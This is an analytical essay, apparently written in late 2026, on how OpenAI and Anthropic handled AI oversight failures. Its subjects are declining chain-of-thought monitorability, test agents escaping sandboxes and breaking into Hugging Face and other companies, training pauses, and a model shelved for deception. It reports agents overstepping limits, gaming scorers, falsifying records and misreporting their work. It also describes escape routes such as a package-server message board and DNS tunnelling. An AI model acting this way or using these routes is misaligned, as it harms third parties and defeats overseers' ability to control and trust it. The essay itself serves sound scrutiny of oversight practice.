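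The two layers also overlap in OpenAI's evidence. The company simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, part of the difference could come from misbehaviour that the judge missed.

Tests based on actions are better evidence. In one test, an automated reviewer refused the model permission to do something. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

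The AI Security Institute saw worse behaviour in simulated hacking exercises. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on a simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to show this behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning but often went ahead anyway. The chain of thought therefore remained useful for understanding Astra, though it had become less reliable.

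### A goal without a minimum

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for monitorability, and Korbak and colleagues did not propose a minimum either. OpenAI did most of what they had asked. It tested Astra, published a bad result and explained why it was releasing the model anyway. It is also investigating whether it can reverse the change in future models and studying other ways to monitor them, such as reading their internal activity.

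Such a goal constrains what a developer measures, publishes and researches, but no test result requires it to delay a launch. Suppose Alder's monitor caught 90 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour with last year's model and catches 70 with this year's. If Alder's rules require at least 80, the executive must delay the launch or openly break the rules. If Alder has only stated that monitorability is important, she can weigh the loss against the model's other improvements, approve the launch and describe her decision honestly. A score of 68 will then look acceptable for next year's model. Vaughan found that NASA came to accept damaged seals in the same gradual way.

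A fixed minimum monitorability score has drawbacks too. Nobody yet knows how much monitorability is enough for a given danger, and a developer that must reach a score will be tempted to train for it, which could make the reasoning less honest. A minimum might also block a well-behaved model while allowing a worse one that is easier to monitor. Alder could avoid much of this by requiring an outside review instead of an automatic halt whenever the score falls by more than a set amount.

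Korbak and colleagues had suggested another response that needs no fixed minimum. If monitorability declines during training, a developer can release an earlier version of the model from the same run. OpenAI might have had this option with Astra, because the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. An earlier version would probably have been easier to monitor but less capable, and perhaps less well aligned. If future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it will soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

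## Test agents that broke into other companies: the warnings and the decisions

Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs three times that agents were getting outside the limits of their training or tests. They stopped the tests once, for about two days, and agents broke into Hugging Face after the restart. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August. The episode led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

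### How the test worked

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company switched off the filters that block such work for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Safety therefore depended on the sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents in the sandbox could install software from an internal package server, which many of them accessed with shared credentials.

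Two models took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a review triggered by a launch would not have examined it.

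Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and an agent that keeps working on an impossible task can make progress only by cheating. ExploitGym estimates that nobody can break into roughly 30–40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another.

### The warnings of May and June

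The problems began during training, before the hacking test. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.

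OpenAI does not name this team or say whom the team told or whether it could have stopped the training. The company's chronology lists no response to the sighting, and agents were still exchanging messages through the server in June.

The delay did more damage than it would have in an ordinary security breach, because the model was still learning. Agents that completed a task by going outside their limits earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as training continued. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model trained while the first board was open. If someone had stopped the training in May and closed the board, OpenAI would have lost some training time but might have avoided teaching the model to go outside its limits.

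The second warning came during an ExploitGym evaluation. Agents gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run "was not required".

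Their advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, and a responder who stopped every suspicious run would soon make the tests useless. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, and they were communicating with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Both facts showed that the agents had left the exercise. The responders apparently did not know that agents had taken over the server the day before, since OpenAI describes finding the evidence only on 5 July. OpenAI does not say whether anyone had told the responders about the sighting in May.

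OpenAI also doesn't say who could have overruled them. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation, had the final say. In Alder's case, the reviewers at least knew which executive would decide.

### The restart of 7 July

The next investigation began after the agents generated so much traffic that the package server stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other evidence that someone had compromised the server at administrator level. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, so by this point they clearly had the authority to interrupt the work.

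Over the next day, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials from new research tasks, blocked the flaw and reported it to the company that makes the software. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The responders had identified the board on 27 June, but eight days later their findings either had not reached their leaders or had reached them in a form that did not convey the importance of the discovery.

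This gap probably influenced the decision to restart. Someone who knew about the compromised server but not the message board would have seen a software fault that OpenAI had already fixed. They would have had less reason to think that the same agents might look for another way out and that the new server would need to withstand them. OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July, but neither its report nor METR's identifies who approved them. OpenAI's researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

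The fix lasted only a few hours. The earliest runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. They set up a new message board the same day. A short, closely watched trial with a small group of agents might have revealed the problem before OpenAI launched the rest.

OpenAI does not mention a product deadline or a competitor in connection with the restart, and no published evidence shows that commercial pressure caused it. A longer stop would also have harmed safety, because the company needs these evaluations to decide what safeguards a model requires. But OpenAI's safety case for the tests in effect depended on containing the agents, and the company restarted the tests two days after learning that the agents had taken over part of the container.

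### The attack and the alert of 19 July

OpenAI's chronology lists no further alert for eleven days after the agents regained internet access. During that time nobody at the company appears to have known enough to stop the runs, and the agents became far more organised.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most had started with impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored them. They had already worked out the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out more about the scorer.

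METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but could not determine why, and OpenAI doesn't describe a decision to stop them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

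When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

A security tool finally raised the alert that exposed the agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, took full control of one of OpenAI's underlying machines and created a new administrator account. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

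That disclosure was quick, but OpenAI has not always volunteered such information. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a September Reuters story in The Straits Times, mentions another case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI did not disclose that incident until Reuters reported it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

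Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of which had small gaps. They also spoke with nine researchers. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

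OpenAI chose the period METR would study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions about the agents. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its repairs would succeed or how it had handled the investigation. The sighting in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July fell outside that period. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within it, but METR's task was to study the agents rather than the people who supervised them. Almost everything publicly known about those two decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

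METR had recommended a wider inquiry. According to a July report in The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. OpenAI's arrangement provided those facts within about five weeks of the disclosure.

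The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The records were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR caught Sol making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, affecting about 7% of those examined. The cases they saw were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

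OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from redactions it pointed out. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

### New rules for stopping an agent

OpenAI's planned changes closely match several of the failures. The company is writing escalation triggers, which define which behaviour staff must report and how they must respond. Its examples of such behaviour include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary. The team that saw both in May would have had to report them under such a rule.

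OpenAI also plans to clarify who makes which decisions in incidents involving misaligned models, including who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The technical report does not name the people or positions that will have this authority. According to the report, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee oversaw the repairs, but its account of the decisions before the attack mentions neither body.

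The most specific change gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert before they pause the activity. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. If staff had applied the rule to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

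The 30-minute rule might not have helped on 27 June. The responders quickly discovered that the scanning came from an authorised hacking test, so some might have called the alert false, while others would have called it true because the agents had left the test. The rule works only if the escalation triggers define in advance whether such an alert counts as true.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. Before the attack, it mainly applied chain-of-thought monitors to its employees' use of coding agents, and paid less attention to research runs. It now aims to monitor every model connected to tools. It is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people on call don't respond. It is also building tools that find and halt every run of a particular kind, which staff needed in July. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but on 29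 July they found another version still running.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have detected the early activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning for days. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack and making its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover the claim. A model that writes out less of its reasoning, as Astra does, would also give a monitor less to detect.

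Later testing gives another reason for caution. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks in October attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's estimate also covers only when the staff would have known, which is just part of what went wrong in June. Even if the monitor had worked perfectly, somebody would still have had to act on its alert.

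### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs of unintended internet access and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, which it made public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

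The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
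|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 | Anthropic gives few details, but says the model had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Argued in its reasoning that the environment was simulated |
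| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

No warning reached Anthropic's staff, whereas the responders at OpenAI had received one and dismissed it. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run, and their reasoning recorded what they were doing. In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 test, the model wrote that the system was real. Nobody read the reasoning in time to stop the models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

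Anthropic responded quickly once it looked, but after identifying the three incidents on Friday 24 July, it waited until Monday 27 July to notify Irregular and the affected organisations. It may have needed the weekend to confirm the facts, but the models had taken credentials from some of these organisations, which could have started replacing them on Friday if warned then.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

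Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Carefully testing the connections before each evaluation could have found the open one, and live monitoring could have stopped the models after they used it. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of records after a test finished.

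In April the company had assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had strengthened its monitoring of the agents its employees used. It admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. OpenAI had left the same kind of gap. Both companies gave less attention to models under test than to models at work, although they had deliberately removed safeguards from the ones under test.

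Anthropic had also used automated monitors to flag training tasks that rewarded cheating or could not be solved honestly. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the models' behaviour, but it has not found a definite cause.

The emergency review missed the fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 records that it thought might involve internet access. The search missed a set of records from tests that did have access, and staff noticed them only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The company found no other case as serious as the four already known.

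All four break-ins happened in the kind of test that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The January incident is particularly awkward because Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in February. The staff who wrote it did not know that an early version of the model had already attacked real systems. Anthropic had the evidence in its files, but the people assessing the model never received it.

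### A second explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were part of a simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By 9 September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the real company, which its July account had not mentioned.

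Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting the models from different points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even with clearer evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's restraint had seemed encouraging, but it continued the attack in most of the repeated attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

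In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat a target they believed to be real.

Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves the agent running while people decide what to do. An automatic stop will interrupt more harmless tests, but it gives on-call staff no chance to rationalise letting the agent continue. In Anthropic's own trials, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Separate monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards would have missed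 the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic also changed its rules for outside testers. Before every evaluation, they must check that the environment is sealed. They must also monitor the models continuously and tell the models which systems they may attack. Anthropic wants such limits written as instructions, because "you should not access the internet" still applies if a model discovers a connection. The models had previously been told only that no connection existed. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, which would remove one of the main reasons OpenAI's agents left their exercise.

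METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic promised it access to records from outside the periods of the break-ins and allowed employees to share confidential information, so the inquiry could cover more than METR's work at OpenAI did. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no findings about the break-ins. For now, the public has only Anthropic's account, and the company has already had to correct the number of incidents and their cause.

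## Models held back: the training pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work over safety concerns in 2026. OpenAI has published more about its stoppages, which overlapped. They ranged from removing a few employees' access to one model to halting most work with OpenAI's strongest systems.

| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming |
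|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to a long-running model | Failures that staff saw while using it | Over by 20 July | New tests, monitoring and user controls |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Varied by project | A separate review of each project |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks from late July | Better isolation and monitoring |
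| Astra work below a new security standard | A possible Critical rating on 7 August | Varied; much of it still paused on 18 August | Meeting the standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and the possible rating | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | End unclear | A confirmed repair and further attack tests |
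| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within scope and on honesty | Cancelled | None announced |

OpenAI's posts of August and September do not identify who ordered a stop. The company's framework leaves launch decisions to Altman, and he defended the August measures himself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the press, but the published accounts do not establish whether she made it.

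### The stops of July and August

By 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it had already paused and resumed internal use of one model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was trained for long tasks and used by a limited group of employees. It failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitors that follow a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised both the pause and the disclosure. He doubted the fix, because monitoring does not remove a model's tendency to get around its restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task.

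After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the remaining projects one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers.

OpenAI's next hold came on 7 August, after tests pointed to a possible Critical rating, and covered Astra work that did not meet the stricter security controls. A White House official said the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

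Some of Astra's training and testing continued because it already met the new standard, and OpenAI moved the rest into more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment research first, which makes sense because a pause that also stops safety research may last longer than necessary.

OpenAI said on 18 August that the new controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an outside estimate that investigating the Hugging Face attack used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power. The four-year pledges for Stargate average about $14 million an hour, so the delay was probably far more expensive than the investigation.

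OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before proceeding, but did not publish how much evidence would be enough. Ten days later, it restarted the large run, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were training for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did not necessarily delay the version that customers received in September.

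Former OpenAI director Helen Toner considered the pause a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing AI development means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. This is a fair test, but outsiders could not apply it to the restart of 28 August because OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

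### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. It had tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

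The company then had to show that it could release such a model safely. To prevent misuse, it had trained Astra to refuse disguised requests for forbidden hacking help. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters also screen the requests.

To see whether Astra might attack on its own initiative, OpenAI adapted the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without the safeguards used for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had concentrated its alignment work on this kind of restraint, and Astra did sometimes attack targets outside its task in the AI Security Institute's exercises.

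OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. It reserved advanced hacking work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other customers, it added a monitor that can pause a task in ChatGPT and prompt the user to review the next action. This review isn't available in software connected directly to the model, so the task ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

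The commercial stakes were high. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run yet, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. The Critical rating limited what most customers could do with the model and delayed its release. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The company could still sell Astra within four weeks because it judged its own new safeguards sufficient.

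### The stop that failed on 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues and a public blog post. OpenAI had given it an offline copy of the web and no access to the live internet. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines, but the system blocked them. It then guessed that the task came from a published benchmark, downloaded the questions from the offline copy and searched them for the answer, but did not find it.

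Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the agent then tried to contact a public chatbot and the system blocked this too. But the training environment could still use DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent found a service that accepted questions as DNS lookups and forwarded them to an outside chatbot. After its first attempts failed, it extended its wait for a reply from 6 seconds to 19. It received the answer "The capital of France is Paris" and sent 18 more questions, including four about how to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

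OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's August rule allowed them 30 minutes.

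An automatic stop that fails can be worse than none if people see the run continuing and conclude that nothing is seriously wrong. OpenAI's staff may have reasoned this way. Alder's executive could make the same mistake if she assumed that the release software would lock automatically whenever a model failed a test.

The agent did little damage, but OpenAI responded more forcefully than it had to the far more serious warnings of May and June. It permanently stopped training the model, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, went further and said that "all inference" with these models, meaning any use of them, had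 stopped. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had not been enough.

OpenAI's safety case for the run helps explain the size of the response. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held, but the first was false. That gave OpenAI a reason to stop, even though nobody had suffered serious harm. Other runs might also have depended on the first assumption.

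OpenAI proposed compulsory safety documents on 28 September, three days after disclosing the escape. Such a rule would require a developer to state its assumptions in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a result that contradicts them, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone had tested those assumptions. A stronger safety case for the September run would have included evidence that the DNS route was closed and that the automatic stop worked.

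It is not publicly known when the pause ended or whether OpenAI lifted it for every model at once. Training has probably resumed at least in part, since OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. By then the company had added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent's route, and limited DNS lookups to a short list of approved addresses.

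### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts.

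Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify the evaluations. Without the names or scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a fixed standard or whether OpenAI decided after seeing the results that they were unacceptable.

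Both faults make a model harder to correct. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server and its password fails. A corrigible agent would ask what to do, but one with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might use an administrator's password from an old file, then report that the move went smoothly. The company would have had no chance to refuse and would not know that there was anything to reverse. Published accounts do not mention GPT-6.1 Astra resisting shutdown, so it failed only part of Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility.

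In the same tests, the model was better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which an agent gives up too early, and Jain said that safety involves a trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent meets 100 obstacles and its users would want it to ask before proceeding at 10 of them. A cautious version asks at 60 obstacles, including all 10, so 50 of its questions waste the users' time. After training against laziness, it asks at only 20, including 7 of the 10. Users will probably prefer this version because it asks only 13 unnecessary questions, but it also proceeds without asking at three obstacles where they would have wanted to make the decision themselves.

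OpenAI therefore gave up a product that was better in ways customers would notice. It had let users' approval decide the release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but this time it gave the safety findings more weight than the gain in performance. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new flagship would have been especially useful.

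OpenAI also had a substitute. At the conference on 29 September it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model, at one-fifth of Astra's price, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Customers already had the original Astra. As with the fallback plan for GPT-4o in 2024, having another model ready made it easier to accept a bad result. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent that misreports its work could drive away business customers.

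The decision covered only the public release. OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Jain said the company sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That leaves open what standard applies when employees use the same model, since they might give it access to OpenAI's own code and computers.

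### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic has published fewer details about its pauses. It stopped its hacking tests in July. On 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces and computer systems in which models practise.

On 14 August, however, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to pause. Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because a company can suspend some training environments while still developing the model. But readers in mid-August could easily have concluded that Anthropic was not pausing anything.

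In November, a spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. Delaying pretraining, the initial training on text, can leave expensive chips idle, but at that point the company has not yet promised customers a finished product. Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders cannot judge its cost.

### Internal checks or public exposure

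OpenAI may have held models back because its checks worked or because the public was watching. Most of the triggers came from inside the company. Employees noticed the long-running model's failures, OpenAI's evaluations raised the concern about Astra's hacking abilities, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Outsiders would probably not have noticed the 19 questions that an agent sent to a chatbot in September. OpenAI also announced the two-week pause only after it was over, which would be an odd choice if it had paused mainly for publicity.

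But the risk of public exposure clearly influenced some of these decisions. Hugging Face had announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Astra slowdown came the same week the Trump administration briefed companies on a plan to evaluate models before release. The September pause followed several days of reports about OpenAI agents attacking government websites and leaking users' images. OpenAI was slower to speak when it faced no immediate exposure. It kept quiet for weeks about agents taking over a German wiki, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

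In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping agents that were scanning the company's own network. In September, OpenAI paused nearly everything its strongest models were doing after a single agent reached a chatbot. Between the two incidents, the company had improved its monitoring, introduced a rule about when to stop, and gone through a public scandal. Internal checks found the problem in September, and the scandal probably made managers more willing to act on it. But the harm to Hugging Face might have changed their minds even if nobody outside had found out, so the dates don't show how much the publicity mattered.

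OpenAI denied that the August measures were simply a reaction to the breach. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar advances elsewhere, according to Axios. The risk of losing staff may also have been a factor. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems.

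David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned this autumn, is more critical. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argues that the company fixes problems only after they appear, and that this guarantees failures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cites the Hugging Face attack and the failed stop in September. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several independent protections prevent a single fault from causing a disaster.

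OpenAI drew the opposite lesson. It said the hold on its long-running model had reinforced the value of releasing systems gradually and learning from their failures. This approach works when the first failures are small and reversible. Every hold OpenAI has described followed failures of that kind, except the one after the Hugging Face incident, when the harm had already reached another company. Robinson objects that the developer of a more capable model may not get a harmless first failure to learn from.

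### Models that staff think nobody should release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy a monitor.

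Some of these people think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. Mills does not name the employees or publish test results, and two dozen sources can't show what most of the staff believe. The claims about hidden reasoning are plausible, though, given what OpenAI had already reported about Astra. Anthropic had also just gone public, which gives both the fears and the companies' replies a financial context. Its shares fell below their offer price in early trading that day, although IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* does not claim that the report caused the fall.

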